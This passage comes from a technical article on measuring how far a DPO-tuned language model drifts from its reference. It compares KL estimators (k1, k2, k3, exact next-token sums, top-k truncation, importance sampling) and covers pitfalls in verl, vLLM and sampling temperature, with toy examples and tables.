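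The library verl lets the user choose among k1, k2, k3 and the absolute log-ratio at each token. For k3, the code also caps each token's value at 10 nats "for numerical stability". The cap applies when the reference model gives the sampled token more than about 14 times the policy's probability, or when the policy gives it more than about 60,000 times the reference model's. This prevents a single token from dominating the average, but it also biases k3 downward. In the example with two openings, the rare "I" would contribute 10 nats instead of 500,000. The expected estimate at that position would then be 0.19 nats instead of 0.69, however many answers the researcher sampled.

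The verl metric `actor/ppo_kl` compares the current policy with the slightly older policy that generated the batch. Most of verl's loss functions compute it as the mean of the plain log-ratio over tokens, though one logs the mean absolute log-ratio under the same name. The metric is easy to mistake for drift from the reference model, but it covers only the latest updates, so it can stay near zero throughout a run in which the policy moves far from its reference.

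An example command from OpenRLHF, another training library, selects k2 and puts the KL in the loss. *A Comedy of Estimators* lists settings that make OpenRLHF, verl and a third library, SkyRL, use k1 in the reward. Readers therefore need to know the configuration as well as the library to tell which estimator produced a KL in a paper.

PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate* may be the most convenient function for a measurement script. It returns one k3 value per token and leaves the caller to apply the mask and choose between a sum and a mean. According to its documentation, the estimate is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the distribution whose log-probabilities the caller passes as the sampling one. This condition matters for DPO. On other text, the result is still never negative, but it estimates neither the reverse nor the forward KL.

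In the toy example, token-summed k3 averages 33.9 nats on 100-token strings from the reference model, although the reverse KL is 19.3 and the forward KL is 22.3. On the same strings k1 averages −22.3, and the negative sign at least shows that the text did not come from the policy. When k3 is computed on stored preference pairs, its sign does not reveal this mistake.

A small artificial input settles most doubts about what a function returns. Suppose a response has ten tokens and the policy's log-probability is 0.1 higher than the reference model's at each one. Every combination gives a different result, except that k1's sum over tokens is the same as its whole-response value:

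| Estimator | Sum over tokens | Mean over tokens | Whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| k2 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| k3 | 0.048 | 0.0048 | 0.37 |

These numbers only identify the formula. They do not estimate anything, since nobody sampled the tokens. The test needs enough decimal places to tell k2 from k3, and a larger input to expose a limit such as the one in verl.

### A good value with the wrong gradient

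Much of the recent criticism of k3 concerns training, where the KL estimate is part of the loss and the code differentiates it with respect to the policy's weights. Those weights affect the KL through both the log-ratio of each response and how often the policy produces that response. Differentiating an average over responses already sampled captures only the first effect. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* shows that k1 then has an average gradient of zero, k3 has the gradient of the forward KL, and k2 has the correct gradient despite its biased value. In the one-token toy example, the derivative of the true KL with respect to the probability of A is 1.386, and differentiating k1, k2 and k3 gives 0, 1.386 and 1.875. *EMA Policy Gradient* finds the same pattern for single tokens and constructs estimators whose values and gradients are both correct. verl's "k3+"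 option pairs the value of k3 with the gradient of k2. Even a correct gradient at each token is incomplete for a whole response, because it omits each token's effect on the KL at later ones.

The effects on training vary. *On a few pitfalls* reports little difference between k3 and a correct gradient when an 8-billion-parameter model stayed near its reference, but k3 made little progress in bringing a model of that size close to a very different 70-billion-parameter one. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, subtracting k3 from the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every penalty strength tested, while using k3 in the loss kept training stable but produced worse models than using k1 in the reward. These gradient problems don't affect KL estimates for a finished DPO model, because its weights are fixed and nobody differentiates the estimate. Only the estimator's bias and variance matter,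 so k2's correct gradient is a reason to train with it, as in the OpenRLHF example, but not to report its biased value as the KL.

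## Summing exact next-token divergences

The estimators k1, k2 and k3 judge each step of a response by the one token that the policy happened to choose. Both models, however, assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary at that step, so a script can calculate the KL between the two next-token distributions exactly. Amini and colleagues recommend summing these exact values along each sampled response:

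S(y) = Σ_t Σ_v π(v|x, y_<t) · [log π(v|x, y_<t) − log π_ref(v|x, y_<t)]

Here t counts the steps of the response y, and v runs over the whole vocabulary, including the end-of-sequence token. The KL estimate is the average of S over the sampled responses and prompts.

The script samples a response from the policy and runs both models over the prompt and response, as it would for k1. At each step, it converts both models' raw scores (logits) into log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary, computes the inner sum and adds it to the total. A model's output at one position predicts the token at the next, so the first term comes from the position of the last prompt token. A script that reads only the response positions would miss the first term and add a meaningless one after the end.

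Amini and colleagues call S a Rao–Blackwellized estimator. Rao–Blackwellization reduces noise by replacing a random quantity with its average given part of the sample. Here that part is the prefix, and the random quantity is the log-ratio of the next token, whose average given the prefix is the next-token KL. Averaging token-level k3 the same way gives the same result, because its correction has a mean of zero.

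### The randomness that remains

S is unbiased because, by the chain rule, sequence KL equals this sum averaged over responses from the policy. Unlike k1, S is never negative, apart from tiny rounding errors, because every term is a KL divergence.

In the original toy example, the next-token KL is the same after every prefix, so any 100-token response gives S = 19.3 nats, which is the exact sequence-level KL. Single-response estimates have a standard deviation of 5.5 nats with k1 and 2.0 nats with token-summed k3.

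S also avoids k3's problem with nearly abandoned tokens. In the earlier example with the openings "Sure" and "I", the exact sum includes "I" even if the policy never samples it, so it gives the correct 0.693 nats every time.

S still varies because the prefixes are sampled. Consider two-token responses in the earlier variant, where the toy models differ by 2 nats after a first token B but not after an A. The first step always contributes 0.193 nats. The second contributes 2 nats if the policy starts with B, which it does one time in five, and nothing otherwise. So S is either 0.193 or 2.193 nats, with a mean of 0.593 and a standard deviation of 0.8.

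Length adds to this variation because longer responses have more terms. Suppose both models ended the original toy responses at random with the same probabilities, and the lengths had a standard deviation of 20 tokens. S would then have a standard deviation of 3.9 nats, even though every step contributed the same amount.

A large divergence can also go undetected if it occurs only after a rare prefix. In the earlier example with three responses, S includes the full 20 nats in any sample if the responses differ in their first token. But suppose both models choose some opening 2% of the time, and the policy then writes something the reference model would not. If the models otherwise match, S is zero for the other 98% of responses, and a small sample can miss the divergence entirely, as it can with k1.

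The prefixes must also come from the policy. *EMA Policy Gradient* describes exact KL as always on-policy, meaning that it needs no correction when the text came from another model, but this is true only of the next token after a given prefix. In the two-step example, text from the reference model starts with B half the time, so the average of S would be 1.193 nats instead of 0.593. The result would still look plausible, because S is non-negative on any text.

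### When k1 is less noisy

Amini and colleagues also state a theorem that S never has a higher variance than k1. This is true for a single step but can fail for a sum over several steps. In the single-step case, the variance of a token's log-ratio is the variance of its average given the prefix, plus the variance around that average, and the exact calculation removes the second part.

To see how, write each token's log-ratio as the exact KL at that step plus a leftover, ε_t, which averages to zero. Then k1 = S + Σ_t ε_t, and

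Var(k1) = Var(S) + Var(Σ_t ε_t) + 2 Cov(S, Σ_t ε_t)

The covariance is negative when a token with a low log-ratio tends to lead to prefixes where the models differ more. If it is negative enough, k1 has the lower variance. The two-step example does this if, after a B, the policy always writes a token to which the reference model gives a probability of e^−2. The table compares it with the reverse case, where the 2-nat difference follows an A:

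| Models differ at the second step after | True KL (nats) | Standard deviation of k1 | Standard deviation of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, which tuning made less likely | 0.593 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| A, which tuning made more likely | 1.793 | 1.35 | 0.80 |

In the first row, k1 adds −0.916 for the B and +2 for the next token, which partly cancel. S replaces the −0.916 with the average, 0.193, so nothing offsets the +2. The proof by Amini and colleagues uses a separate copy of the response for each step and treats the copies as independent, so it omits the covariance between steps.

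Reinforcement learning researchers have faced the same problem when estimating one policy's performance from data that another policy gathered. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) explains that conditioning is not guaranteed to reduce the variance of a sum when each term conditions on something different, and gives extra conditions under which the variance does fall. *Conditional Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Learning* (2019) also notes that high covariances between terms can outweigh the lower variance of each term.

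The exception occurs only when the models differ substantially. When they are close, the standard deviation of k1 is about √(2·KL). Each next-token KL depends on the squares of small log-ratios, so the standard deviation of S falls in proportion to the KL. If every log-ratio became ten times smaller, the standard deviation of k1 would fall by a factor of about 10 and that of S by a factor of about 100. The exact sum is therefore most useful for nearly identical checkpoints, where estimating the KL with k1 takes thousands of responses.

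At larger KLs, a script can compute both estimators from the same model outputs and compare their standard errors. The two averages should agree to within the standard error of their difference. If they don't, the responses probably were not sampled from the policy's own distribution, or the code has a bug.

### The comparison on GPT-2

Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on a DPO model whose reference was a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on IMDb movie reviews. They sampled 5,000 training examples, drew four responses to each prompt, formed all six possible pairs, and used a sentiment classifier to pick the more positive response in each pair. DPO on these pairs produced a policy that favors positive reviews.

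For the measurement they took 512 reviews from the evaluation set and used the first 2 to 8 tokens of each as a prompt. The policy wrote 4,000 responses to each prompt. They then computed each estimate from 1, 5 or 10 responses per prompt and repeated this until they had used all 4,000. The table gives the mean estimate in nats, plus or minus its standard deviation over the repetitions:

| Estimator | 1 response | 5 responses | 10 responses |
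|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Horvitz–Thompson | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| k3, whole response | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| k3 with the best λ | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Exact next-token sum | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

If these deviations describe the mean over all 512 prompts, as the earlier check of the 0.16 suggested, multiplying them by √512 gives a standard deviation for a typical single response of about 3.6 nats under k1 and 2.5 nats under the exact sum. Every repetition used the same prompts, so these figures exclude the variation among prompts.

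The exact sum has about half the variance of k1. Allowing for rounding in the published figures, k1 would need between 1.8 and 2.5 times as many responses to match its precision. The exact sum also had the lowest reported standard deviation consistently across prompts, so the exception described above did not matter here.

That is a useful saving, but k1 was already accurate to about 2% of the KL with one response per prompt. In the earlier example with 1,024 prompts, halving the variance among responses to the same prompt would reduce the standard error only from 0.31 to 0.28 nats. Amini and colleagues also used the exact sum to plot KL during reinforcement learning runs, and they saw the same overall trend with k1.

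Two of the alternatives were no better than k1. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which comes from survey sampling, weights each distinct response by its probability divided by its chance of appearing in the sample. With one response these are equal, so the estimator is exactly k1. With more responses it stays almost the same as k1 unless the policy generates the same response more than once. Using the best λ for k3, which the authors estimated from 1,000 samples, made no visible difference either. This agrees with the normal example in the previous section, where even the ideal λ would reduce the variance by only about 0.002% at a KL of 6.76 nats.

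### Why whole-response k3 came out low

The k3 estimator with λ = 1 is unbiased in theory, but it averaged 6.28 nats instead of 6.76. Amini and colleagues attribute the difference to numerical instability in computing the ratio r = π_ref/π for whole responses, and the high standard deviation to the variance of r, which can be unbounded for some prompts. The largest ratios came from negative reviews, which the reference model often wrote but the policy had almost stopped writing. The instability was worst for neutral and negative prompts.

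Those rare reviews could also explain the low average, although this is an inference from the published figures and not a claim in the paper. k3 and k1 differ only by r − 1, so the gap of −0.48 nats means that r averaged 0.52 in the sample instead of 1. A sample that lacked many of the responses with very large ratios would produce this kind of shortfall.

The apparent precision of the result supports the same conclusion. With 4,000 repetitions and a standard deviation of 2.54, the average of 6.28 has a standard error of 0.04 nats. An unbiased estimator should almost never miss by twelve standard errors unless the sample lacks the rare values that account for most of the estimator's variance. The reported standard deviation corresponds to about 57 nats for a single response, whereas k3's would be about 860 nats in the normal example with the same KL.

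In that example, half of the mean of r comes from samples that occur about once in 8,500 draws, so 4,000 responses to one prompt would usually contain none. Averaging over 512 prompts recovers part of the missing mean, but far more is missing for prompts with a higher KL. At 15 nats, the samples that supply half of the mean occur about once in 50 million draws.

Other explanations fit less well. Rounding errors in the log-probabilities that average zero and are unrelated to r would raise the mean of r, because after exponentiation a positive error increases r more than an equal negative error decreases it. Sampling from a truncated version of the policy could lower the mean, but it would normally also make k1 differ from the exact sum, and both were 6.76. The published numbers aren't enough to rule out a numerical fault, but a histogram of the log-ratios would help to check for one.

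### Earlier uses of the same sum

Researchers had already used the estimator when Amini and colleagues described it as absent from the existing literature. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) gives the same formula in an appendix and notes that it is unbiased. In a footnote to their DPO experiments, Rafailov and colleagues define sequence-level KL as "the sum of the per-timestep KL-divergences", which could mean either the exact sum or a sum of values estimated from sampled tokens.

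Amini and colleagues added an analysis of its variance, a comparison with other estimators, and a version for estimating gradients. The method has spread slowly, and in December 2025 *A Comedy of Estimators* still listed k1 and k3 as the most common estimators in practice.

### The cost of the full vocabulary

The exact sum needs very little extra arithmetic. To find the probability of one token, a model has to compute a logit for every token in the vocabulary, because the probabilities must sum to one. A k1 script therefore already computes all these logits, but discards nearly all of the information in them. If the model represents each position by 4,096 numbers, each logit takes 4,096 multiplications, and the exact sum adds only a few more operations per logit. Amini and colleagues conclude that the two estimators have total running times of the same order.

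Memory is the larger concern. *EMA Policy Gradient* puts the typical vocabulary of current models at 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 150,000, storing both models' distributions for 256 responses of 200 tokens would take about 15 billion numbers, or 61 gigabytes at 32-bit precision.

A measurement script can avoid storing all the logits by processing one response at a time, which takes about 0.24 gigabytes, or one block of positions at a time, which takes less. It can discard each block's logits after adding the block's divergences to the total. If the two models do not fit in memory together, the script can run them one after the other, save only the 4,096 numbers that each model's output layer receives at each position, and recompute the logits from them later.

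Training is more demanding because computing the gradient usually requires storing or recomputing the logits. *Efficient KL Divergence Estimation via Truncated Top-K Integration for Large Language Models* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calls the memory cost of the full sum prohibitive during training. That objection mostly doesn't apply to a finished DPO model, because measuring its divergence requires no gradient. The exact sum is impossible, however, if either model is available only through an interface that returns log-probabilities for just a few tokens.

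### Keeping only the most likely tokens

A top-k approximation computes the inner sum over only the k tokens with the highest probability under the policy. (This k is unrelated to the names k1, k2 and k3.) For 256 responses of 200 tokens, keeping 32 tokens per step reduces the 15 billion stored numbers to about 3.3 million. The omitted terms can be large compared with a small KL, even though a few tokens usually hold most of the probability.

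Suppose the models agree on the relative probabilities within the top k tokens and within the rest, and differ only in how much probability the top k have in total:

| Policy's total for the top k | Reference model's total | Exact KL at this step (nats) | Top-k sum (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.041 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.041 | −0.039 |

In the first row, tuning has concentrated the policy's probability on its most likely tokens. The omitted terms are negative, so the top-k sum is 65% too high. In the second row, tuning has spread probability to less likely tokens, and the top-k sum is negative although the exact KL is not. These errors do not average out over steps or responses. If every step of a 100-token response were like the first row, the estimate would be 4.1 nats instead of 2.5.

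A simple improvement is to treat all the tokens outside the top k as one token. This adds P · log(P/Q) to the sum, where P and Q are the total probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to those tokens. The result is the KL between two coarser distributions, so it is never negative and never higher than the exact KL. It equals the exact KL in both rows of the table, but it misses any differences in how the two models divide probability among the grouped tokens.

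*EMA Policy Gradient* removes the bias for any k by sampling. At each step it draws one extra token from outside the top k, in proportion to the policy's probabilities, and adds P times that token's log-ratio. The result is the exact sum when the top k covers the whole vocabulary, and it relies on a single sampled token, like k1, when k is zero. A version that takes less computation instead adds the log-ratio of the response's own token whenever that token falls outside the top k. It is also unbiased but noisier, and it needs only the log-probabilities of the top-k tokens and the sampled token.

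The evidence for leaving out the correction comes from training. With k = 32, *EMA Policy Gradient* trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search engine, and average accuracy was 42.2% without the correction and 42.3% with it. The experiment used the forward KL and measured the quality of the trained model, not the accuracy of a KL estimate. Wang and colleagues report that their top-k estimator closely tracks the exact sum with almost no variance. But an estimator with low variance can still be biased, and how much probability lies outside the top k depends on the models and the prompts. A researcher who has to truncate can check the bias by computing both the truncated and exact sums on a few dozen responses.

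## Inferring drift from the preference dataset

Every estimator so far needs responses sampled from the policy, and generating them is usually the slow part of the measurement. DPO training code skips that step because it scores the preferred and rejected responses in the dataset, and it normally logs the average implicit reward for each. Dividing these rewards by beta gives the average log-ratios. With a beta of 0.1, an average reward of −2.2 on preferred responses means that their log-probabilities are on average 22 nats lower under the policy than under the reference model.

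Inferring drift from the preference dataset needs no extra computation, provides estimates throughout training, and works for old runs even if nobody kept the weights. Its drawback is that the responses come from the dataset rather than the policy.

### The case for reading the log as forward KL

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, argue that the log approximates forward KL. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO. If the reference model has learned to imitate them, they are distributed roughly like its own responses, and

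−E[log π(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x)] ≈ KL(π_ref‖π)

where y_w is a preferred response. The average reward on preferred responses should therefore start at zero and fall as the policy moves away, even though DPO is supposed to favor those responses. *From r to Q* made the same argument earlier and compared runs with and without the initial fine-tuning. The preferred rewards fell in the first case, but in the second they stayed above zero. A positive average cannot be minus a KL divergence, so the approximation clearly fails there.

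Rafailov and colleagues then used the approximation in an experiment. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses at seven values of beta. As sequence KL increased, the win rate judged by GPT-4 first rose and then fell. They found much the same pattern when they instead plotted win rate against the square root of the negative mean log-ratio on held-out preferred responses. The square root follows earlier work on reinforcement learning, which modeled reward as a function of √KL.

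The match suggests that the two quantities tend to increase together in this setup. It does not suggest that their values are similar, because a curve that rises and then falls would still do so if its horizontal axis were stretched or compressed. Win rate plotted against training time has a similar shape. Under weak regularization, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best within the first quarter of an epoch and then got worse. The log may therefore help locate the point where a run starts to deteriorate, but it does not give the run's KL in nats.

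### When the responses do not match the reference model

The average log-ratio over text from a source μ is KL(μ‖π_ref) − KL(μ‖π), so the argument is exact when μ is the reference model. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses reduces KL(μ‖π_ref), but the loss doesn't show how much remains because it is the sum of KL(μ‖π_ref) and the entropy of the responses, which is unknown for human-written text.

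Many DPO runs do not use this recipe. Song and colleagues fine-tuned their summarization models on human-written reference summaries and took the DPO pairs from a separate preference dataset. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* fine-tuned the reference model on all the responses, both preferred and rejected. When a developer applies DPO to a ready-made chat model using a public dataset, there is little reason to expect a match.

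Song and colleagues also object that a more realistic assumption is that the reference model generated both responses in each pair before anyone labeled them. The preferred and rejected responses together then follow the reference model's distribution, but the preferred ones alone do not. Under this assumption, the forward KL is minus the average log-ratio over both preferred and rejected responses. Using only the preferred responses gives too low a value if tuning has raised their log-ratios relative to those of the rejected responses.

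The 100-token toy example, with its reverse KL of 19.3 nats and forward KL of 22.3, shows how much the source matters. Only the dataset changes between the rows of this table, which uses a beta of 0.1:

| Dataset | Preferred reward | Rejected reward | Margin | Forward KL inferred from preferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred 50% A, like the reference model; rejected 40% A | −2.23 | −3.62 | 1.39 | 22.3 |
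| Both from the reference model; the response with more A's preferred | −1.84 | −2.62 | 0.78 | 18.4 |
| Preferred 60% A; rejected 50% A | −0.85 | −2.23 | 1.39 | 8.5 |
| Preferred 70% A; rejected 60% A | 0.54 | −0.85 | 1.39 | −5.4 |

The preferred reward gives the correct forward KL only in the first row. In the second row, the average of the two rewards is −2.23, which corresponds to the correct 22.3 nats.

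The reward margin, the difference between the two rewards, does not estimate either divergence. Dividing it by beta gives 13.9 nats in three rows and 7.8 in the other. The margin depends on how much the preferred and rejected responses differ in the features that tuning changed. Pairs that differed by 20 A's instead of 10 would have twice the margin under the same policy. Like the DPO loss, the margin also does not reflect any change that affects both responses equally.

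Even the direction of change can mislead. Suppose the preferred responses are 60% A, and training gradually raises the policy's share of A from 0.5 to 0.8:

| Policy's share of A | Mean log-ratio on preferred responses (nats) | Sequence KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | −0.2 | 8.2 |
| 0.8 | −8.5 | 19.3 |

The logged value rises, returns to about zero and then falls, while the policy moves steadily away from its reference. Someone who saw only the third reading might conclude that the policy had barely moved.

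The choice between training and held-out pairs also affects the estimate. During the first epoch, the code normally scores each pair before updating the model on it, so most of the logged responses are new to the policy. In later epochs, the policy has already trained on these responses, so their log-ratios no longer represent those of new responses from the same source.

Scoring fresh samples from the reference model instead of the dataset avoids these problems, but it still gives only the forward KL.

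### Probability that moves off the data

Forward and reverse KL can differ greatly after DPO because, as in the earlier three-response example, the loss barely constrains responses outside the dataset. If log-ratios fall on both preferred and rejected responses, and those responses represent a large part of what the reference model produces, then probability has moved elsewhere. The condition matters because the exact strings in the dataset usually have almost no probability to lose. But we can't tell from the log where the probability went, and the reverse KL depends heavily on how unlikely the new responses were under the reference model.

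Suppose the dataset matches the reference model, and tuning moves some of the policy's probability to a group of responses that have a total probability of e^−50 under the reference model. The relative probabilities within this group, and among all other responses, stay the same.

| Policy's responses in the new group | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 24.3 |
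| 90% | 2.3 | 44.7 |

If half of the policy's responses are of the new kind, each of the remaining responses has lost half its probability, so its log-ratio is −0.7. With a beta of 0.1, both logged rewards would be −0.07 and the margin would be zero. The drift would look very small in the log, although the sequence KL is 24.3 nats.

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether probability moves this way, using a tree of choices small enough to track the probability of every path. They fine-tuned a recurrent neural network on three paths and then trained it on a single preference between two of them. Training with DPO or either of the two related losses moved substantial probability to paths outside the data. Repeated DPO runs distributed this probability differently, which fits the argument that many policies can minimize the same loss. A dataset with one preference is deliberately extreme, so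 the experiment shows that the shift can happen but not how large it is in a language model.

A falling preferred reward does not show whether such a shift is useful or harmful. In a simulation by Song and colleagues, responses shared features that let DPO generalize from the data. Preferred responses became less likely, while the best response, which was missing from the data, became more likely. In another simulation, without shared features, DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses, although nothing in the data indicated whether they were good.

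### How forward KL can become arbitrarily large

The forward KL can also be much larger than the reverse KL. Song and colleagues prove that the forward KL has no upper limit even when DPO learns the true rewards almost perfectly on average over the reference model's responses. In their example, the reference model produces one response with probability 1/n⁴. The learned reward is too high by n for that response and exactly right for all others. The mean squared error is therefore n² · 1/n⁴ = 1/n², which approaches zero as n grows.

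But the policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(reward/β), so an error of n multiplies the rare response's weight by e^(n/β). That factor grows much faster than n⁴, so almost all of the policy's probability moves to the rare response, and the forward KL grows roughly as n/β − 4 ln n.

For example, let n be 10 and beta 0.1, and suppose the true rewards are all equal. The rare response has a reference probability of 1 in 10,000, and the mean squared error is only 0.01. The forward KL is about 90.8 nats because the policy assigns almost no probability to the responses the reference model normally writes. The reverse KL is only 9.2 nats because the policy nearly always gives a response that the reference model gives 1 time in 10,000.

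This is a worst case and does not predict what a typical run will do. The change would be visible in the log, since nearly every response from the reference model would have an implicit reward of about −9.1. It would be a mistake to read the resulting 90.8 nats as sequence KL, which is about a tenth as large.

### Reweighting the dataset

If the reference model wrote the responses, the reweighting mentioned earlier can in principle recover the reverse KL from them. Let w be the probability ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Then

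KL(π‖π_ref) = E_ref[w · log w]

where the average is over responses from the reference model. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the method needs a sample of about exp(KL(π‖π_ref)). The threshold is uncertain by a factor that depends on how much the log-ratio varies among the policy's responses. The required sample therefore grows exponentially with the very quantity that the researcher wants to measure. One of their examples uses two binomial distributions, and with the right probabilities it is the same as the toy example:

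| Response length (tokens) | Reverse KL (nats) | Responses needed, exp(KL) | Responses for an effective sample size of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 7 | 22 |
| 25 | 4.8 | 120 | 2,200 |
| 50 | 9.6 | 15,000 | 4.8 million |
| 100 | 19.3 | 240 million | 2 × 10¹³ |

The last column uses the effective sample size, a common measure of how many equally weighted responses the sample is worth. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) describes its link to the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the average squared weight. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that sample sizes based on variance are often far larger than necessary, but even the smaller size required is impractical for long responses. Accuracy also improves slowly beyond that size. In *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), part of the error bound shrinks only as the fourth root of the sample size, so halving that part takes sixteen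 times as many samples.

For a dataset with many prompts, the exponent is the average KL over prompts. Song and colleagues measured 69.0 nats for a DPO model with 2.8 billion parameters. Reweighting at that KL would require around 10³⁰ responses, but their preference dataset has 92,900 training pairs, or about 186,000 responses. Even if the reference model had written them all, reweighting could work only for a KL well below 12 nats, because the natural logarithm of 186,000 is 12.1.

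An estimate from an inadequate sample can look plausible even when it is far off. With 100,000 reference responses in the 100-token toy example, the reweighted average is usually below 1 nat instead of 19.3, because the sample rarely includes the responses with large weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that the variance calculated from such a sample is also an unreliable check.

The average weight is a better one. It should be 1 for responses from the reference model, but in this example it is usually below 0.1. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) plot the average ratio during training and find that it falls. They use the ratios to weight the DPO loss, and argue that the fall helps in the way early stopping does. In a KL measurement, the same fall would be a sign that the sample lacks the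 responses with large weights.

Dividing by the sum of the weights makes them average 1 but doesn't add the responses missing from the sample. The result is a weighted average of the sampled log-ratios, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. In the toy example it usually falls between about 4 and 9 nats, which looks plausible but is less than half the true value. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this version needs essentially the same sample size as the unnormalized estimator.

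Another remedy is to cap the weights, which *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) describes as a way to deal with a few very large ones. Capping stabilizes the estimate by reducing the influence of the responses that account for most of the reverse KL. In the toy example, a typical policy response has a weight of about e^19, so a cap of e would reduce its contribution by a factor of tens of millions. Responses that the reference model cannot produce never enter the average.

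Nguyen and colleagues cap the weights in their loss and consider the missing responses an advantage in training because the policy receives no updates from them. But they sampled new responses from the policy to measure the KL of their trained models.

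## Sampling temperature, truncated decoding and persistently negative readings

A DPO-tuned model assigns a probability to every token, but serving software often changes those probabilities before sampling a token. Researchers who sample responses for a KL estimate may also change them, on purpose or because of a default setting. They therefore disagree, sometimes without noticing, about whether the KL should describe the policy as trained or as deployed.

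The most common change is to the temperature, τ. The sampler divides the model's logits by τ before converting them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, a lower one concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a higher one spreads it out. The scoring step, which computes the log-ratios, also has a temperature. If both steps use 1, the average log-ratio estimates the sequence KL between the models as trained. If both steps use τ, with both models' logits divided by τ in scoring, it estimates the KL between the models at that temperature. If the script samples at τ but scores at 1, the average log-ratio estimates neither of these KLs.

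The table gives all three in nats per token for the toy example, where the policy produces A with probability 0.8 and the reference model produces it with probability 0.5. Temperature does not change the reference model's probabilities because its two tokens are equally likely.

| Temperature τ | Sample and score at 1 | Sample and score at τ | Sample at τ, score at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (limit as τ approaches 0) | 0.193 | 0.693 | 0.470 |
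| 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.469 | 0.388 |
| 0.7 | 0.193 | 0.324 | 0.302 |
| 1 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.057 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 0.193 | 0.026 | −0.066 |

Over 100 tokens, sampling at temperature 0.7 and scoring at temperature 1 gives an estimate of 30.2 nats instead of 19.3. Raising the sampling temperature to 3 gives −6.6 nats, with a standard error of about 0.4 for 256 responses. Using a hundred times as many responses would reduce the standard error to about 0.04, but the estimate would stay near the same wrong value.

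The earlier identity for text from another source μ gives the mismatched reading as KL(μ‖π_ref) − KL(μ‖π). This is 0.469 − 0.081 = 0.388 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.026 − 0.092 = −0.066 at a temperature of 3. The reading turns negative because a high enough sampling temperature moves the policy's text closer to the reference model's distribution than to the policy's own.

A low temperature can also produce a negative reading. Suppose the reference model gives A a probability of 0.9, so that tuning has flattened the distribution instead of sharpening it. The true KL is then 0.044 nats, and the KL with both models at a temperature of 0.5 is 0.047, but sampling at 0.5 and scoring at 1 gives −0.070. For a single prefix, the effect of a small change in temperature is

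d/d(1/τ) E_τ[log π − log π_ref] = Cov_τ(log π, log π − log π_ref)

where E_τ and Cov_τ are the mean and covariance over tokens sampled at τ. Cooling therefore raises the reading if tuning favored the tokens that the policy now finds likeliest, and lowers it if tuning favored unlikely ones.

Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, as sampling does in the limit of zero temperature. It gives only one response per prompt, so repeated runs agree and the reading seems to have no sampling error. In the toy example, that response is a string of A's with a log-ratio of 47.0 nats. Scoring both models at a temperature near zero doesn't help much, because the divergence approaches zero where the models prefer the same token and grows without limit where they prefer different ones. If the reference model gave A a probability of 0.4, the KL would be 0.33 nats at a temperature of 1, 0.91 at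 0.5 and 4.1 at 0.1.

Summing exact next-token divergences computed at temperature 1 partly protects the estimate from a mismatch in sampling temperature. Each divergence is computed from the policy's own probabilities, whichever token was sampled, so the estimate in the toy example stays at 19.3 nats at every sampling temperature. With real models, the prefixes still come from the sampler's distribution instead of the policy's, but the error is likely to be smaller than with k1.

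### Defaults that change the measurement

The widely used generation software vLLM by default returns log-probabilities from the model's raw output, before it applies temperature or penalties, according to its *v1 guide*. A script that samples at temperature 0.7 and reuses those log-probabilities computes the mismatched reading without any error message. vLLM can return the processed values instead, but the script must then process the reference model's logits in the same way.

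If temperature is applied to the policy but not the reference model, the estimator estimates the KL from the tempered policy to the untempered reference. This is a true KL divergence, so it can't be negative, but it counts the effect of temperature as drift. At a temperature of τ = 0.5, the toy policy would have a KL of 0.081 nats per token from its own untempered version. Dividing log-probabilities by τ without renormalizing is also wrong, and would turn the toy example's 0.469 nats into 0.777.

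Reinforcement learning libraries differ in whether they divide logits by the sampling temperature when computing log-probabilities. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) read the source code of 18 frameworks for *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* and found that verl, OpenRLHF and TRL's GRPO trainer do this for the trained model. If the code also does it for the reference model, the logged KL is the KL at the sampling temperature. ROLL samples by default at a temperature of 0.95 with two kinds of truncation and does not divide by the temperature.

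Settings can also come from outside the script. In another framework, the code leaves one truncation setting blank, and the serving software fills it in from a file stored with the model. A measurement script should therefore set every sampling option explicitly, including those that should be off.

### Tokens that the sampler removes

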